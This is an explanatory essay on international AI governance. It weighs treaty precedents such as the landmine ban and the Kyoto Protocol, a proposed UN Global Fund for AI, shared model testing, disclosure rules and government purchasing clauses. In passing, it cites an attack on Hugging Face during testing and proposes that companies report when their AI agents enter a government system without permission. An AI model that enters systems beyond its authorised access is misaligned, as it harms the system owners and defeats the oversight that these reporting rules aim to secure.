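The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is an encouraging precedent. Governments adopted it in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China, after talks that required consensus had failed to produce a ban. More than 160 countries joined, and most of the roughly 50 countries that had made these mines stopped. The United States stayed out but hardly used them for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, although it supplied some to Ukraine in 2024. The treaty cannot be the only reason for this restraint, which began before 1997.

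Frontier AI differs from landmines because its production is more concentrated and the product is more valuable. Most landmine producers could join the ban, and many armies could manage without the weapon. If the United States and China stayed out of an AI treaty, its members would be promising to control models they mostly do not make.

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect in 2005 without the United States and set no emissions limit for China. The countries that remained bound by their targets met them as a group, but global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by roughly 40 per cent between 1997 and 2012. A treaty that limited only its own members' AI development could fail in the same way.

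AI rules could work better than the Kyoto Protocol if governments made them a condition of sale. American AI companies need customers in Europe and Japan, which a coal power station in Ohio did not. To keep those customers, they might accept a European test or disclosure rule even if the US government disliked it. But such rules would not cover incidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

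### Which of Guterres's requests need American consent?

The Global Fund for AI depends least on the United States. The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, could create the fund by vote, and contributions would be voluntary. Thirty governments or companies giving $100 million each would reach the $3 billion target without any American public money. European countries, Japan, China and the Gulf states are all free to contribute, so the United States is not solely responsible for the lack of pledges so far.

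American policy could still limit what the fund buys. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and the export rules Washington issued in October 2023 required licences for advanced chips sent to several very poor countries, including Somalia and South Sudan. The fund could pay for recordings, training and small models without such licences. The United States is also responsible for 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget, so late American payments could weaken the staff needed to set up the fund.

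Common testing needs American cooperation only for some models. Governments can agree on report formats and test methods among themselves, and they can test any open-weight model. They can also buy access to most released models, as long as the company's terms allow the tests. The European Commission can also demand access to models on the EU market.

Foreign testers need the developer's permission to test an American model before its release, and the US government could discourage a company from sharing a model that officials consider sensitive. Without American cooperation, other countries could compare models carefully after release but would often learn about a dangerous one too late. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described might help if the two governments shared what they learned.

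Other countries have more power over disclosure than over any other part of AI governance. A government with a large market can require a company to publish a model's energy use or test results before selling it there, even if the company trained the model in Virginia. The EU, for example, could change its law to make public the energy figures that developers already have to document. Small countries can read, at no cost, what companies publish for Europe or California, although Congress could override California's law.

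Governments can also set rules for AI companies through purchasing contracts. Australia could require every company that sells AI to its government to report within days if one of the company's agents enters an Australian system without permission. Small countries could negotiate together for the same clause, and none of these governments would need Washington's consent.
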